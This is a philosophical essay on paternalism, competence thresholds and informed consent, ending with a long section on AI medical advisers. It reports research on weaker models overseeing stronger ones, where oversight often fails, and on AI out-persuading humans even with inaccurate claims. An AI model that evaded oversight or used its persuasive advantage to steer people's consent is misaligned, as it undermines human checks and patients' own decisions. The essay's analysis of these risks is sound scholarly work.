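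Niko Kolodny, whose criticisms Pettit is answering, thinks the more basic complaint is about being another person's social inferior. He holds that only individual human beings, not collective bodies, can be superior to someone in this sense. A hospital committee that could overrule patients would therefore dominate them on Pettit's account, but on Kolodny's only its individual members could be their superiors.

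The argument from non-domination does not assume that the parties are equal, and a wide gap in power makes it stronger. Philosophers disagree about whether domination requires such a gap. Andreas Schmidt thinks that two perfectly matched gunslingers dominate each other. MacRae objects in *Does domination require unequal power?* that we could then no longer use the idea of domination to identify what is distinctively wrong with the kindly master. Patients usually have less power than the hospitals that treat them, so the argument applies to them on either view.

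A gap in knowledge also limits how much a veto can achieve. Pettit counts misrepresenting an option as interference, so an expert who could mislead a patient without being caught would dominate her even if he always obeyed her refusals. She would need an independent way to check what he told her.

### How far each reason reaches

Self-ownership and integrity mainly protect the body, though they may extend a little beyond it. Judith Thomson argued that touching a man's shoes against his will is a small wrong even when he isn't wearing them. Someone who defends deference only by appealing to the body can object to forced surgery, but has little basis for objecting to an expert who takes over a person's choice of career.

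Autonomy applies much more widely. In *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I*, Enoch (2020) describes people whose lives lack it, including one who stumbles into a career and another who lives in the only place that was ever open to him. Non-domination applies similarly widely. The basic liberties Pettit wants to protect include managing your own affairs, communicating with others, moving house and making contracts, all of which an expert could control without touching anyone.

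Preventing abuse and maintaining trust are reasons for advisers to defer to their clients in any field where people rely on advice, including law and accounting. How strong these reasons are depends on how often advisers in the field abuse their position and on what clients would do if they lost confidence in them.

People's decisions conflict more often when they concern something other than their own bodies. A Jehovah's Witness can refuse blood without preventing anyone else from having it, but a citizen who blocks a new law blocks it for everyone. Pettit therefore limits the basic liberties to choices that all citizens can make at the same time. Estlund rejects giving each citizen a veto over political decisions, because unreasonable people could then block even changes that would make the existing arrangement more just. A patient's right to refuse surgery is therefore a better model for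 decisions about a person's own work, home or money than for decisions a whole society has to make together.

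## Whether a large enough gap in ability justifies overriding competent adults

Parents decide what a four-year-old eats, when she sleeps and whether she has an injection, and few people think this wrongs her. Yet her body is as much her own as an adult's, and being held down for an injection may frighten her more. Both are reasons for deference that don't depend on who knows more, but they seem insufficient when one person is far less able than another. If so, an even larger gap between a competent adult and an adviser might justify overriding the adult.

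The usual answer is that adults have enough ability to decide and young children don't. Kopelman (2004), in *On Distinguishing Justifiable from Unjustifiable Paternalism*, states the medical version, that only a patient's lack of competence or a threat to others can justify limiting the patient's right to decide. This is a threshold view, on which everyone above a fixed level of ability has the same right to decide, however able others are. Legal tests of capacity work similarly. On the relative view, a person's right to decide depends on how their ability compares with other people's, or with what their society demands.

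### The Namuh

In 1977 the philosopher Francis Schrag told the story of a Flemish explorer, Sicnarf Garhcs, who discovered a people called the Namuh in the early 1700s. The Namuh had two classes, the T's and the D's. The T's ruled the D's, sometimes harshly and unpredictably, and said they did so out of love, because the D's could not choose what was best for themselves. Eventually the T's would "ogtel", or emancipate, each D. In two months Garhcs saw this happen once, to a D who already looked much like a T.

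Schrag expected his readers to condemn the Namuh, then revealed that the T's are adults and the D's are children. "Namuh" is "human" spelled backwards, "ogtel" is "let go", and the explorer shares Schrag's name.

The trick works by hiding the one fact that most readers would consider decisive. Schrag's challenge is to say what makes it decisive. He looked for a trait that clearly separates older people from younger ones, affects whether they can safely run their own lives, and appears at around 21, which he took as the traditional age of majority. He found none:

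| Trait | Why it fails |
|---|---|
| Walking and talking | Most children can do both by the age of six |
| Puberty | It has little to do with choosing well |
| Practical reasoning | It develops gradually, with no clear break near 21 |
| Formal logic, as tested by the psychologist Jean Piaget | It begins at about 12, many adults may never master it, and some who do still manage their lives badly |
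| Earning a living | A child model might do it, while many sick or elderly adults can't |

Practical reasoning is the most plausible candidate for what separates adults from children. Schrag thought it grows gradually, with no short period of change comparable to dawn, so he saw no better case for drawing the line near 21 than near 11 or 31. That seems too strong, since most people's judgment improves much more between 11 and 21 than in the following ten years. Still, some adults reason worse than some 15-year-olds. An age limit may be the best rule anyway, because testing everyone would be expensive and open to abuse. But anyone who defends it this way is using age as a rough sign of ability, and so accepts that ability is what matters.

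Godwin (2020) asks in *Children's Capacities and Paternalism* why, if parents may protect children from the results of their bad choices, it is less justified to protect adults from choices with the same results. If a girl of 12 and a man of 40 refused the same cancer treatment because of the same muddled reasoning, most people would treat the girl but accept the man's refusal.

Restricting children may be justified because it helps them grow into adults who can run their own lives. McDonough and Taylor (2021), in *Disabling Intervention*, object that most philosophical justifications of paternalism in education assume that learners can develop the reasoning considered normal for adults, which excludes students with intellectual disabilities. If helping people grow up were the only justification for restricting them, a vastly more able being could not justify restricting ordinary adults,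 who would never become its equals. But nobody could justify restricting an adult with a severe, permanent disability for their own protection either, and most people accept some protection in that case.

Schrag recognised that if adults may decide for themselves because they usually know what will make them happy, their freedom depends on that remaining true. He imagined a civilisation so complicated that most adults would be in the position children are in now. Adults already need a doctor's permission to buy powerful drugs.

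He still preferred a firm line between children and adults, though he thought it could be as low as 14 or 15. He thought trusting adults to look after themselves was a much safer gamble than trusting rulers to be benevolent, since rulers would lack a parent's natural sympathy and would probably exploit them. He compared the line to a noble lie that everyone believes for their own good. His argument is persuasive against human rulers, but it would be weaker against a ruler who was clearly benevolent. A noble lie also wouldn't restrain anyone who saw through it, unless they had their own reasons to keep up the convention.

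### Wikler's question

Two years later, the philosopher Daniel Wikler raised a similar problem in "Paternalism and the Mildly Retarded". The title's term for people with mild intellectual disabilities was standard at the time, but many people now find it offensive. Wikler asked whether, if normal adults may restrict people less able than themselves, the gifted may also restrict normal adults.

On the relative view, it is hard to see why a large enough gap in ability wouldn't justify overriding competent adults. Defenders of a threshold can reply that normal adults have enough ability for the tasks of ordinary life, such as signing a lease or following a prescription. Someone who can't understand a lease may lose her home, but once she understands it well enough to keep her home, she would gain little from understanding it even better. On this view, having more ability than these tasks require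 gives gifted people no authority over anyone else.

But people choose how difficult to make the leases they write. Wikler returned to the problem thirty years later in a chapter on cognitive enhancement, the use of drugs or other technology to make people more intelligent. Bostrom and Savulescu (2008) summarise his argument in *Human Enhancement Ethics*, their introduction to the book. He accepts that people are unequal in ability and asks whether all competent people should still have the same civic status. States may already stop some mentally incompetent adults from voting, making certain financial decisions or moving about freely. Wikler imagines a large population of enhanced people who surpass a normal person by as much as a normal person surpasses those adults. He tentatively concludes that, in some circumstances, the enhanced might have a duty to treat everyone else paternalistically.

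He thinks the threshold view gives ordinary people no secure protection either. According to *Human Enhancement*, a review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, the unenhanced might not be clever enough to "navigate the society that the cognitively-enhanced create for themselves". Suppose enhanced people replaced leases with contracts that adjusted rent, insurance and medical cover every minute, on terms no ordinary person could follow. A woman who had managed a lease for years might lose her home through a simple mistake, because her abilities, though unchanged, would no longer be enough.

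The same could happen in politics. Douglas (2015), in *The Harms of Enhancement and the Conclusive Reasons View*, notes that people usually think it permissible to have democratic institutions that some cognitively disabled adults can't understand. "Superenhanced" beings might then have a right to create institutions too sophisticated for the rest of us. If so, their existence would make it permissible to exclude ordinary people from politics in ways that are now impermissible. Douglas suggests that losing this protection might itself be a harm.

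*What Should We Do With People Who Cannot or Do Not Want to Be Protected From Neurotechnological Threats?* (2021) suggests that advanced societies already seem to require more and more cognitive ability. But technology also makes some tasks easier. For example, a driver who could never read a map can now follow directions from a phone.

Wikler's argument starts from how disabled people are treated now, which may be unjust. In *They do not want society to regress to accommodate them*, a blog post about an extract from his chapter, one reader points out that many adults with disabilities vote, marry and have careers if they get the support they need. If we owe them that support, enhanced people would presumably owe it to us. Another reader suggests that paternalism is a response to irrationality, not to slow thinking, and that there may be a limit to how rational anyone can be. If so, the gap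 that could justify paternalism might stop growing even as intelligence increased. But speed can matter too, because a tenant who would need a century to work through her contract can't manage it, however rational she is.

Wikler also thinks that ordinary people might unfairly burden the more intelligent by insisting on their right to self-determination. This is plausible if the enhanced would have to give up institutions that greatly benefit them, but less so if they could keep a simple lease available alongside the complicated one. More able people could design simple alternatives more easily, so a wider gap would often leave them with less excuse for not providing any. The conflict is hardest to avoid where everyone must use the same system, such as a currency or a legal code.

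### Equal rights for people of unequal ability

Liberals can argue that equal rights never depended on equal talents. In *Liberalism and Human Genetic Enhancement*, Bognar (2025) imagines a liberal state that offers everyone safe genetic enhancement. Many people refuse it because they distrust scientists, companies and the government. Over time the population divides into groups that differ enormously in health and intelligence. Bognar sees no reason why these groups could not have the same civil liberties and political rights. Many countries already have large inequalities in health without similar inequalities in rights.

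He also asks whether the state could treat people who refuse enhancement as incompetent. By his assumptions, they are making a bad mistake and have ignored plenty of evidence. But he thinks that people who resist evidence still choose autonomously, and that treating them as incompetent would be impermissibly paternalistic and would soon lead to coercion.

This is a good reason not to infer incompetence from a foolish decision. But Bognar's unenhanced citizens can still take part in social and political life, and Wikler's problem arises when unenhanced people no longer can. Bognar also considers an objection from relational egalitarians, who think justice requires people to stand in equal relations to one another. They may predict that the enhanced would turn their advantages into lasting political power and dominate everyone else. If they are right, ordinary people could lose their equal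 rights even if they had a sound claim to them.

The philosopher Ian Carter gives a reason to disregard even large differences in ability. In *Respect and the Basis of Equality* (2011), he argues that respecting people requires treating them as "opaque", by paying attention only to their outward features as agents. The abstract of his talk *Basic Equality and Contexts of Opacity Respect* describes this as "evaluative abstinence", a refusal to act on evaluations of people's basic capacities as agents. It applies to everyone who has those capacities to a minimum degree. John Rawls, whose account of equality Carter builds on, compared such people to points inside a circle, which are all equally inside it however near they are to the centre.

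A bare threshold gives no reason to ignore differences in ability above it, but opacity respect does, and it doesn't require anyone to believe the differences are small. A judge may notice that one party to a lawsuit is much cleverer than the other and still have to give both the same hearing. Likewise, a being that knew exactly how much worse a woman reasoned than it did could still have a duty not to act on that knowledge.

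Critics object that people constantly have to judge one another's abilities, as when doctors assess capacity or employers interview applicants. In *Opacity Respect, Bureaucracy and Philanthropy*, Carter (2019) responds by distinguishing two versions of his view. In one, only the state must treat its citizens as opaque. In the other, individuals must also do so, but only for basic capacities, while the state must disregard some less basic ones as well. On the second version, a surgeon could presumably notice that a patient was bad at statistics and explain the risks with a diagram, but he could not treat her as less entitled to choose.

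Opacity respect does not settle where the minimum level of ability should be, and someone still has to examine people closely enough to find out who falls below it. This kind of respect also protects people from insult better than it protects them from disaster. If ordinary adults were regularly losing their homes because they couldn't understand their contracts, it would be callous for more able people to ignore this out of respect.

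### Why a gap is not enough

Estlund had earlier denied that knowing best gives anyone authority over others. In *Epistocratic Paternalism* (2019), he asks whether a large enough gap in knowledge could. He starts from a presumption against interfering in people's choices about their own lives, and preventing a mistake is not always enough to overcome it. But he accepts an exception called the competence gap proviso. Interference is sometimes justified if the person falls below some threshold of competence and the interference would do enough to prevent serious error.

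Both conditions matter. A four-year-old is below the threshold, but her six-year-old brother may not take charge of her medical care, because he would do no better. A competent adult considering back surgery is above it, so even a brilliant surgeon may not decide for him. Estlund concedes that the name is misleading, because a gap between two people's abilities is probably not enough by itself to justify interfering with someone who is already "quite competent".

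Estlund calls this plausible but does not try to prove it. It fits most people's judgment that a brilliant investor may not take over your savings, even if you would end up much richer. But we have only experienced gaps between human beings, where the expert may be wrong about what you want or may be after your money, and it is hard to know how much of our reaction comes from those dangers. If the investor were certain to be honest and your own choices were certain to leave you destitute, the case for leaving you alone would rest much more heavily on your right to run your own life.

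### Whether the threshold should be fixed

Den Hartogh (2015), in *Do we need a threshold conception of competence?*, rejects the idea that a certain level of ability can settle who decides. People differ in how well they understand and weigh information, and a doctor can try to measure this. But when he says that a patient does it well enough, he is making a moral judgment that her decision should stand even if it is a mistake. Anyone who sets a threshold therefore has to explain its purpose.

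If the only purpose of a competence test were to let people control their own lives, anyone who can tell the options apart and choose between them should pass, including a woman with dementia who wants to keep cooking for herself although she often forgets the stove. Most people require more than that, and Den Hartogh thinks this is because they also care about other things, such as protecting her from harm. Once harm counts, it makes sense to require more ability for more dangerous decisions. He would also consider how much a decision matters to the person's values and how invasive it would be to overrule her. For example, locking people up or medicating them by force threatens their self-respect in a way that making them wear moped helmets hardly does.

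Mark Wicclair objected that a variable standard could make a patient competent to accept a safe treatment but incompetent to refuse it. Den Hartogh agrees that this would be a mistake, because someone who lacks the authority to refuse can't give valid consent either. But he thinks the danger of one option is part of the choice the patient faces, so a choice between a safe treatment and probable death may require more ability, whichever option she prefers.

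In *The Inadequacy of Incompetence* (1990), Charles Culver and Bernard Gert separate the question of whether a patient is competent from the question of whether doctors may overrule her. They hold that a patient's decision should never be conclusive evidence of whether she is competent, but they allow doctors to overrule a competent refusal in a few exceptional cases. Den Hartogh thinks this approach differs only verbally from one that combines the two questions, because both take the same considerations into account in the end.

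Den Hartogh's theory gives a gap in ability more weight than Estlund's does. On its simplest version, a person would gain the right to decide once others had more reason to trust her judgment of her interests than their own. No one would ever gain that right against an adviser who was nearly always right. Den Hartogh rejects this version because overruling people can also damage their trust and self-respect, and because governing oneself has a value of its own. But on his view an adviser's superior judgment could still count in favour of overruling someone, and might be decisive with enough at stake, whereas under a fixed threshold it would not count at all.

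He admits that the best argument for a threshold, at least in law, is that we often make mistakes about other people's real interests. We may also think we are protecting someone when we are really disapproving of her values. A far more able adviser might make fewer of these mistakes, which would weaken the argument. But lawmakers would still need to know which advisers were that reliable, and they could easily be wrong. Defenders of a threshold who appeal to sovereignty are in a stronger position, because their argument doesn't assume that advisers are fallible.

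### Choices that no human can follow

A competence threshold protects people from being overridden only while they can understand the decisions they face. Den Hartogh notes general agreement that competence depends on the task, so a man may be competent to choose his diet but not to manage his estate. His competence can therefore fall when the decision is harder, but not merely because his adviser is cleverer.

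Patients can weigh a treatment's results without knowing how it works, so a complicated treatment does not always mean a hard decision. If a new drug lets nine in ten patients live twenty years longer and blinds the tenth, a woman is above the threshold of competence for choosing whether to take it. On Estlund's view, it makes no difference how much more her adviser knows.

Now suppose a treatment would gradually change how she remembers, reasons and cares about other people. Her adviser can foresee the results but can't describe them accurately in any terms she knows. Whether he says that she will become wiser or that she will care less about her children, she will picture the wrong thing. She can't understand what she is choosing, so by the usual test she lacks capacity for this decision. So does every other human, including a proxy such as her sister. The first condition of Estlund's proviso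 is met, and the second may be too.

A person's right to decide for herself could be preserved by measuring competence in general, so that any adult who can manage an ordinary life may make every decision about her own. But she would then have to guess when making decisions she didn't understand. This standard would also mean giving up the idea that competence depends on the task, which doctors rely on when they let patients with dementia make the decisions they can still handle.

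Refusal offers the patient better protection. She may not understand the treatment, but she understands the life she would keep by declining it, and surgeons must already respect a refusal even when it is uninformed. Her understanding helps only if refusing leaves her life roughly as it is. If she has a disease whose course is just as hard to describe as the treatment, or if everyone around her is having the treatment and her world will change anyway, she can't foresee the results of refusing either.

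She might instead decide something simpler, such as whether to trust her adviser and when the treatment must stop for her to reconsider. She is able to answer those questions if she can check his record or ask people with no stake in the answer. But the treatment might change her so much that she no longer wanted to stop, so she would have to decide beforehand whether that later wish should count.

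Even if she can't decide competently, that alone doesn't permit her adviser to go ahead. A confused patient still has a complaint if nurses hold her down, and Estlund says only that interference below the threshold is *sometimes* justified. Her claims over her own body and life can still protect her when she falls below the threshold of competence.

### From private choices to votes

Estlund's main question is whether a gap in competence could also justify political rule by people who know more, which he calls epistocracy. Under his definition, subjects still authorise the laws, but people need unusually high competence to vote. Nearly everyone already accepts some minimum, since children can't vote. A defender of democracy therefore has to explain why the minimum should not be higher.

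Citizens of a democracy still have power over one another. When they vote on a speed limit, the majority forces everyone else to obey it. But each citizen has the same kinds of legal power over the others as they have over him. Estlund calls this symmetrical subjection. He supposes for the sake of argument that people have a right not to be ruled on unequal terms, and asks whether a large enough gap in competence could limit that right, as it limits the right against paternalism.

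Most people reject paternalism towards competent adults, but Estlund thinks this is a weak argument for democracy, because a voter's claim to keep her power over other people is much weaker than a patient's claim to be left alone. If a town votes against a flood barrier because most residents can't follow the engineering, the flood will also reach the homes of people who voted for the barrier and of children who had no vote.

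But it doesn't follow that the engineers should rule. A democracy that requires seat belts restricts people for their own good but gives each of them an equal vote on the law. Someone can therefore accept paternalistic laws without accepting unequal votes. Estlund leaves open whether the right to equal terms allows fewer exceptions than the right against paternalism.

Estlund's own defence of democracy starts from the idea that political power must be justifiable from every reasonable point of view. If only educated people could vote, others might reasonably suspect that the educated come disproportionately from certain groups, and that this distorts their judgment in ways that cancel out the benefit of their education. Estlund admits that if the educated really would make much better and fairer laws, it is not obvious why a mistaken suspicion should stop them. He doubts that appeals to equality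 will be enough unless democracy also makes reasonably good decisions. He thinks democrats have to answer the challenge from epistocracy, though he does not claim that it is unanswerable, and the challenge becomes more serious as the gap in competence grows.

Informed consent provides little of that answer. Kopelman's rule forbids doctors to override competent patients unless those patients threaten others, and many of the most important political decisions put other people at risk.

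## When the better-informed adviser is an AI

Whether the adviser is a doctor or an AI, informed consent requires that the patient hear what matters to her decision, have some way to judge the advice, and make up her own mind. A more capable AI may explain better than a doctor, but its advice may also be harder to check and harder to resist.

### How AI compares with doctors

Some AI systems now do much better than doctors on tests of diagnosis. In October 2026 Microsoft announced results, published in *Science*, for a system called MAI-DxO. It uses one language model to play five doctors who discuss a case, including one who argues against whatever diagnosis the others favour. According to 字母榜's *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026), an article in the Chinese technology press, MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed about 83 percent of 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, while doctors who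 were allowed to look things up correctly diagnosed about 36 percent.

In one case, a patient kept falling, bruised easily and was losing teeth. GPT-5, working alone, looked for nerve disease and missed the cause. MAI-DxO found that the patient had had a gastric bypass and rarely ate fruit, ordered a vitamin C test, and diagnosed scurvy.

The doctors in the comparison were generalists, as Revell (2026), in *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses*, makes clear. In practice they would have sent many of these patients to specialists, so the result exaggerates AI's lead over medicine as a whole. *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026) used about 150 primary care cases, which are closer to generalists' usual work. It scored each adviser out of 100 on the tests they would order and the treatment they would start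 with:

| Adviser | Diagnostic tests | First treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Opus | 90.3 | 86.6 |
| Doctorina (a clinical AI system) | 89.4 | 83.7 |
| Kimi | 86.4 | 82.4 |
| GPT | 80.5 | 73.2 |
| Gemini | 72.1 | 62.9 |
| Physicians | 66.9 | 61.2 |

All five AI systems scored higher than the physicians, but on treatment Gemini scored barely above the physicians and almost 24 points below Opus. A patient who hears that AI is better than her doctor needs to know which AI system the claim refers to.

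IT之家's *《美国医学会杂志》一论文称AI已超越人类医生，引发行业反对* (2026) describes a 2026 paper in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* in which the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and the investor Vinod Khosla used such research to argue that, for the thinking part of medicine, AI working alone would probably give better care than doctors, with or without AI. They expect doctors who rely on AI to lose skills, and think that keeping a human involved may eventually make care worse. John Whyte, who heads the American Medical Association, replied that some of the studies they cited were only simulations and that others contradicted them. He also cited research in which most patients struggled to get the medical advice they needed from a chatbot. That objection matters for consent because an AI that solves a written case perfectly can still fail a patient who leaves out the important symptom.

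The US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., said that an AI second opinion could be "much better informed than any doctor in the country" (Landi, *RFK Jr.'s AI claims spark physician backlash*, 2026). Six physician groups objected that such talk diminishes doctors' expertise (Littrell, *Six physician groups push back on claims that AI is better informed*, 2026). The physician Robert Wachter gives a better reason for keeping doctors in *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited* (2026). He expects AI to learn to make sense of messy real cases, but thinks that doctors do much more for patients than diagnose them and select treatments, and that patients will continue to value this other work.

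An AI that knows more medicine than doctors would weaken their claim to decide which treatments are worth offering, because that claim rests on medical knowledge. A patient's right to refuse treatment has never depended on such knowledge, so it is less threatened. If she may refuse an operation that every specialist in the hospital recommends, it is hard to see why she should lose that right when an AI agrees with the specialists.

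### Prescribing without a doctor in Utah

In January 2026 Utah began letting an AI system from the company Doctronic renew prescriptions for chronic conditions such as diabetes and high blood pressure. A physician checks the first 250 renewals in each class of drug and about 10 percent after that, according to the law firm Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*. The state's medical licensing board learned of the agreement only after it was made. In April the board recommended suspending the programme (Hooper Lundy, *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program*), in a letter signed by 11 of its 14 members. State officials replied the next day in their *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). In October Utah went further and authorised an AI to issue first prescriptions.

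ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026) describes the new pilot, run by Nolla Health, which covers creams and other topical treatments for mild to moderate acne. An adult verifies her identity, gives informed consent, answers questions about her health and scans her face from five angles. Within about 15 minutes she has a treatment plan and, if appropriate, a prescription. Two physicians must approve each prescription for the first 100 patients. In the second stage, which covers up to 500 patients, the AI prescribes directly and a physician reviews every case afterwards. In the third stage, physicians review a tenth of prescriptions each month, plus any case with a side effect.

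To move to the next stage, the AI must agree with physicians 95 percent of the time and cause no serious adverse events. This is a sensible test for a system meant to be as good as a doctor, but a much better system could fail it. If physicians choose the right treatment 90 percent of the time, an AI that is always right will agree with them only 90 percent of the time. Regulators would have to look at patient outcomes to recognise an AI that is better than physicians.

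*Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor* (Sunil, 2026) quotes Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, who said of the earlier pilot that Utah was "giving something that is not human a medical license". But the patient decides as much as she did before, since she can still refuse the cream or stop using it. She never had the power to decide which prescription medicines she may have, and the AI has taken over that power from the doctor.

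### Telling patients about AI's role

Nolla's patients know that they are using an AI, but a hospital patient may not know that her doctor consulted one. The law professor Glenn Cohen gives an example in *Informed Consent and Medical Artificial Intelligence* (2020). A man has prostate cancer, and his physician recommends surgery over monitoring the tumour. She explains the operation and its risks carefully, but doesn't mention that she based her recommendation on an AI's analysis of his records.

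Cohen concludes that American law generally would not hold her liable for this. No earlier case settles the question, so he compares AI with things courts have already dealt with.

- **Other sources of medical knowledge.** A doctor's recommendation may draw on old lectures, journal articles and her last thirty patients. Nobody expects her to list these, and if AI is simply another source, she need not mention it either.
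- **A substitute surgeon.** Courts have sided with patients who agreed to one surgeon and got another, or whose surgeon let someone who wasn't a doctor do part of the operation. An AI that effectively makes the recommendation is a little like an undisclosed substitute.
- **A conflict of interest.** In *Moore* (1990), the Supreme Court of California held that a doctor must disclose research or financial interests that may affect his judgment. This comparison fits best when a hospital adopts AI to save money.

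Cohen also thinks that an AI whose reasoning nobody can follow is like aspirin if there is good evidence that the AI works. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades without knowing how it worked, because they had good evidence that it did. Cohen contrasts this with a doctor who picks treatments using a Magic 8-Ball, a toy that gives random answers, which a patient would certainly want to know about.

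He finds the case for disclosure strongest when the patient asks about AI, when the system is especially opaque, when it plays an outsized part in the decision, or when its purpose is to cut costs. His general conclusion suited the AI of 2020, which usually gave doctors one more thing to consider. As doctors come to accept AI's recommendations automatically, the comparison with a substitute surgeon becomes more convincing. Patients also seem to care whether AI is involved. In the British experiment on consent conversations, far fewer people were satisfied when they believed an AI had taken part.

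Some legislatures have acted before the courts. Since 2025 California has required health facilities to label clinical messages written by generative AI and tell patients how to reach a human, unless a licensed professional has reviewed the message. A Texas law in force since January 2026 requires healthcare providers to tell patients when they use AI in their treatment. Under these laws a patient learns that AI played a part. That is easy to disclose but may not help her much. She would learn more from hearing how often the system is right about people like her and what it is optimized for.

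*Can AI Respect Patient Autonomy?* (2023) similarly argues that patients can give informed consent without an explanation of an opaque AI's internal workings if they know what part it plays in the decision and have the other information they need. Canterbury, likewise, needed to know his risk of paralysis but not how his surgeon had worked it out.

### The values inside a ranking

The bioethicist Rosalind McDougall thinks an AI's aims are the greater worry. In *Computer knows best?* (2019), she discusses Watson for Oncology, an IBM system that ranked cancer treatments for individual patients. Ranking treatments requires a measure of which is better. If that measure is length of life, the judgment that living longer matters most is already built into the ranking, though a patient might care more about avoiding suffering.

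Suppose one treatment gives patients an average of 24 months to live, 12 of them in hospital, and another gives 18 months, 2 of them in hospital. The first ranks higher if the AI compares survival, but the second ranks higher if it compares months at home, with 16 against 12. Both rankings use the same facts, and a patient who sees only one may think it is a purely medical conclusion, when it also depends on which outcome matters more to her.

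McDougall proposes "value-flexible" systems, which ask patients about their priorities and rank treatments accordingly. The philosopher Ezio Di Nucci replied in *Should we be afraid of medical AI?* (2019) that machine learning could make treatment more personal. He also accused her of confusing advice with decision-making, since a ranking does not stop anyone from choosing the second treatment on the list. That is true, but the UK Supreme Court's ruling in *McCulloch* shows how advice can limit a choice. If the AI leaves a treatment off the list, the patient may never learn that it exists.

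Human doctors have hidden values too, but those values vary from doctor to doctor, so a second opinion can reveal an option the first doctor left out. If two hospitals use the same AI, a second opinion at the other hospital may leave out the same treatment for the same reason.

In *Artificial Intelligence, Patient Autonomy and Informed Consent*, Günther (2024) examines these problems under British and Californian law. He warns that AI can make some value-laden choices without meaningfully involving the patient. He adds that patients usually have good reason to trust what human experts tell them, but can't simply extend this trust to a machine, especially if they don't notice that it has replaced the expert.

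A highly capable AI could address much of McDougall's worry. It could rank the treatments under many different sets of priorities, find where the rankings diverge, and ask the patient about those points. Few doctors have time for that. But the patient would have to trust that the AI had asked the right questions and used her answers honestly.

### Judging advice from a more capable adviser

One way to check an expert is to have another expert argue against it. Khan and colleagues tested this in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). Two language models read a passage and defended opposite answers to a question about it. The judges could not read the passage, but they could see quotations from it that a program had verified. Human judges answered 60 percent of the questions correctly without help and 88 percent after following a debate. Judges also did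 better as the debaters became more persuasive, which suggests the truth was easier to argue for.

Rahman and colleagues studied a more realistic dispute in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), asking people to judge factual claims about COVID-19. People who heard two AI advisers argue opposite sides were about 10 percent more accurate than those who heard only one. Those with mainstream beliefs gained about 15 percent, while sceptics gained less than 5 percent. Debate may therefore help least when a patient already distrusts what most doctors say.

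In Khan's experiment, the answer was in the passage and the debaters could quote it. An AI that predicted a patient's future from patterns no human had noticed might have nothing comparable to show her. A dishonest debater can also split a false claim into so many steps that even an honest opponent can't find the faulty one. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) proposes a remedy in which one AI breaks the claim into smaller claims and the other estimates how likely each is to be true. The paper proves that an honest AI can win under this arrangement, but only if the argument does not depend on very small differences in those probabilities.

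These experiments don't show what happens when the experts are far more capable than the judge. Engels and colleagues (2025) tried to estimate this in *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*. They had weaker AI models oversee stronger ones in four games and measured the difference in ability with Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players. A chess player rated 400 points below an opponent can expect to score about one point in eleven games.

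They then calculated the best results possible with a chain of overseers, where each model checks a slightly stronger one, which checks the next once it is trusted. When the final system was 400 points above the first overseer, oversight succeeded 51.7 percent of the time in a debate game. In the other three games, which included finding a hidden flaw in computer code, it succeeded between 9 and 14 percent of the time. The rates fell further as the gap grew.

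The exact figures depend on the games and on assumptions about how skill at overseeing grows with general ability. Patients might also do better than the weaker models, because they can wait to see how earlier patients fared. But the direction of the result gives us less reason to hope that people will always be able to tell good advice from bad by listening to two AIs argue.

### A proof that nobody has to follow

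People can sometimes be certain that an AI is right without following its reasoning. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed. He had found the proof with the company's AI, Claude, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) in the newsletter Understanding AI. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Reading it at one line a second without sleeping would take more than six months. Yet the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day, after several independent checks, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The mathematician Michael Rubinstein also confirmed it by computer, in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

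These checks were possible because checking a proof doesn't require understanding why it works. A proof checker only confirms that each line follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. The people who rely on it must make sure that the checker is sound and that the final line states the Riemann hypothesis. If the checker is sound, even a very clever AI that was cheating or confused could not get a false proof past it.

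A medical recommendation depends on predictions, such as a 1 percent risk of paralysis, which can't be proved but can be tested against what happens to patients. A person might therefore reasonably trust an AI's predictions after thousands of them have turned out to be accurate.

The recommendation also depends on how much the patient values each result, and there is nothing to check those values against. Before a computer could verify that surgery was best for Canterbury, someone would have to write down what "best" meant for him, including how much risk he would accept to relieve his pain. A computer could then confirm that surgery followed from his priorities and the predicted risks, but not that he had chosen the right priorities. An AI might point out that his priorities contradicted each other or that he would probably regret them, but he would still have to decide what to do about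 it.

### Consent that the adviser can produce

An adviser may be able to talk patients into the wrong answer even on questions that are theirs to settle. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with skilled human persuaders in almost 19,000 conversations. In most of these, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal before and after discussing it by text for about 14 minutes. The human persuaders included champion debaters, who chose the topics, prepared in advance and could win up to £1,000.

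AI moved opinions 4.6 percentage points further than the debaters did. Coaching the debaters against the same AI narrowed the gap but didn't close it. Among people who started out opposed to a proposal, 48 percent supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to the various groups of humans. In a separate experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to a children's charity. Compared with a neutral chat, AI increased the average gift by 21 pence, and professional fundraisers increased it by 7 pence.

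The AI's advantage seems to have come from how much information it supplied. It wrote 294 words per message, compared with the debaters' 54, and replied almost instantly. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited it to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. People were largely unable to tell when it was wrong. Inaccurate claims persuaded them about as much as accurate ones and left them feeling they had learned just as much.

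The judges in *Montgomery* worried that a patient wouldn't understand a flood of technical information. These experiments suggest that it might also persuade her while leaving her feeling well informed.

The results may not apply directly to medicine. The participants were strangers to their persuaders and had little at stake, and the AI had instructions to persuade them. A woman deciding about a mastectomy would presumably be harder to persuade. The effect also shrank from about 13 points to 2 when the researchers asked again five to ten months later, but by then a patient might already have had the operation. A waiting period before irreversible treatment would help if persuasion wears off within days or weeks, which the study did not measure.

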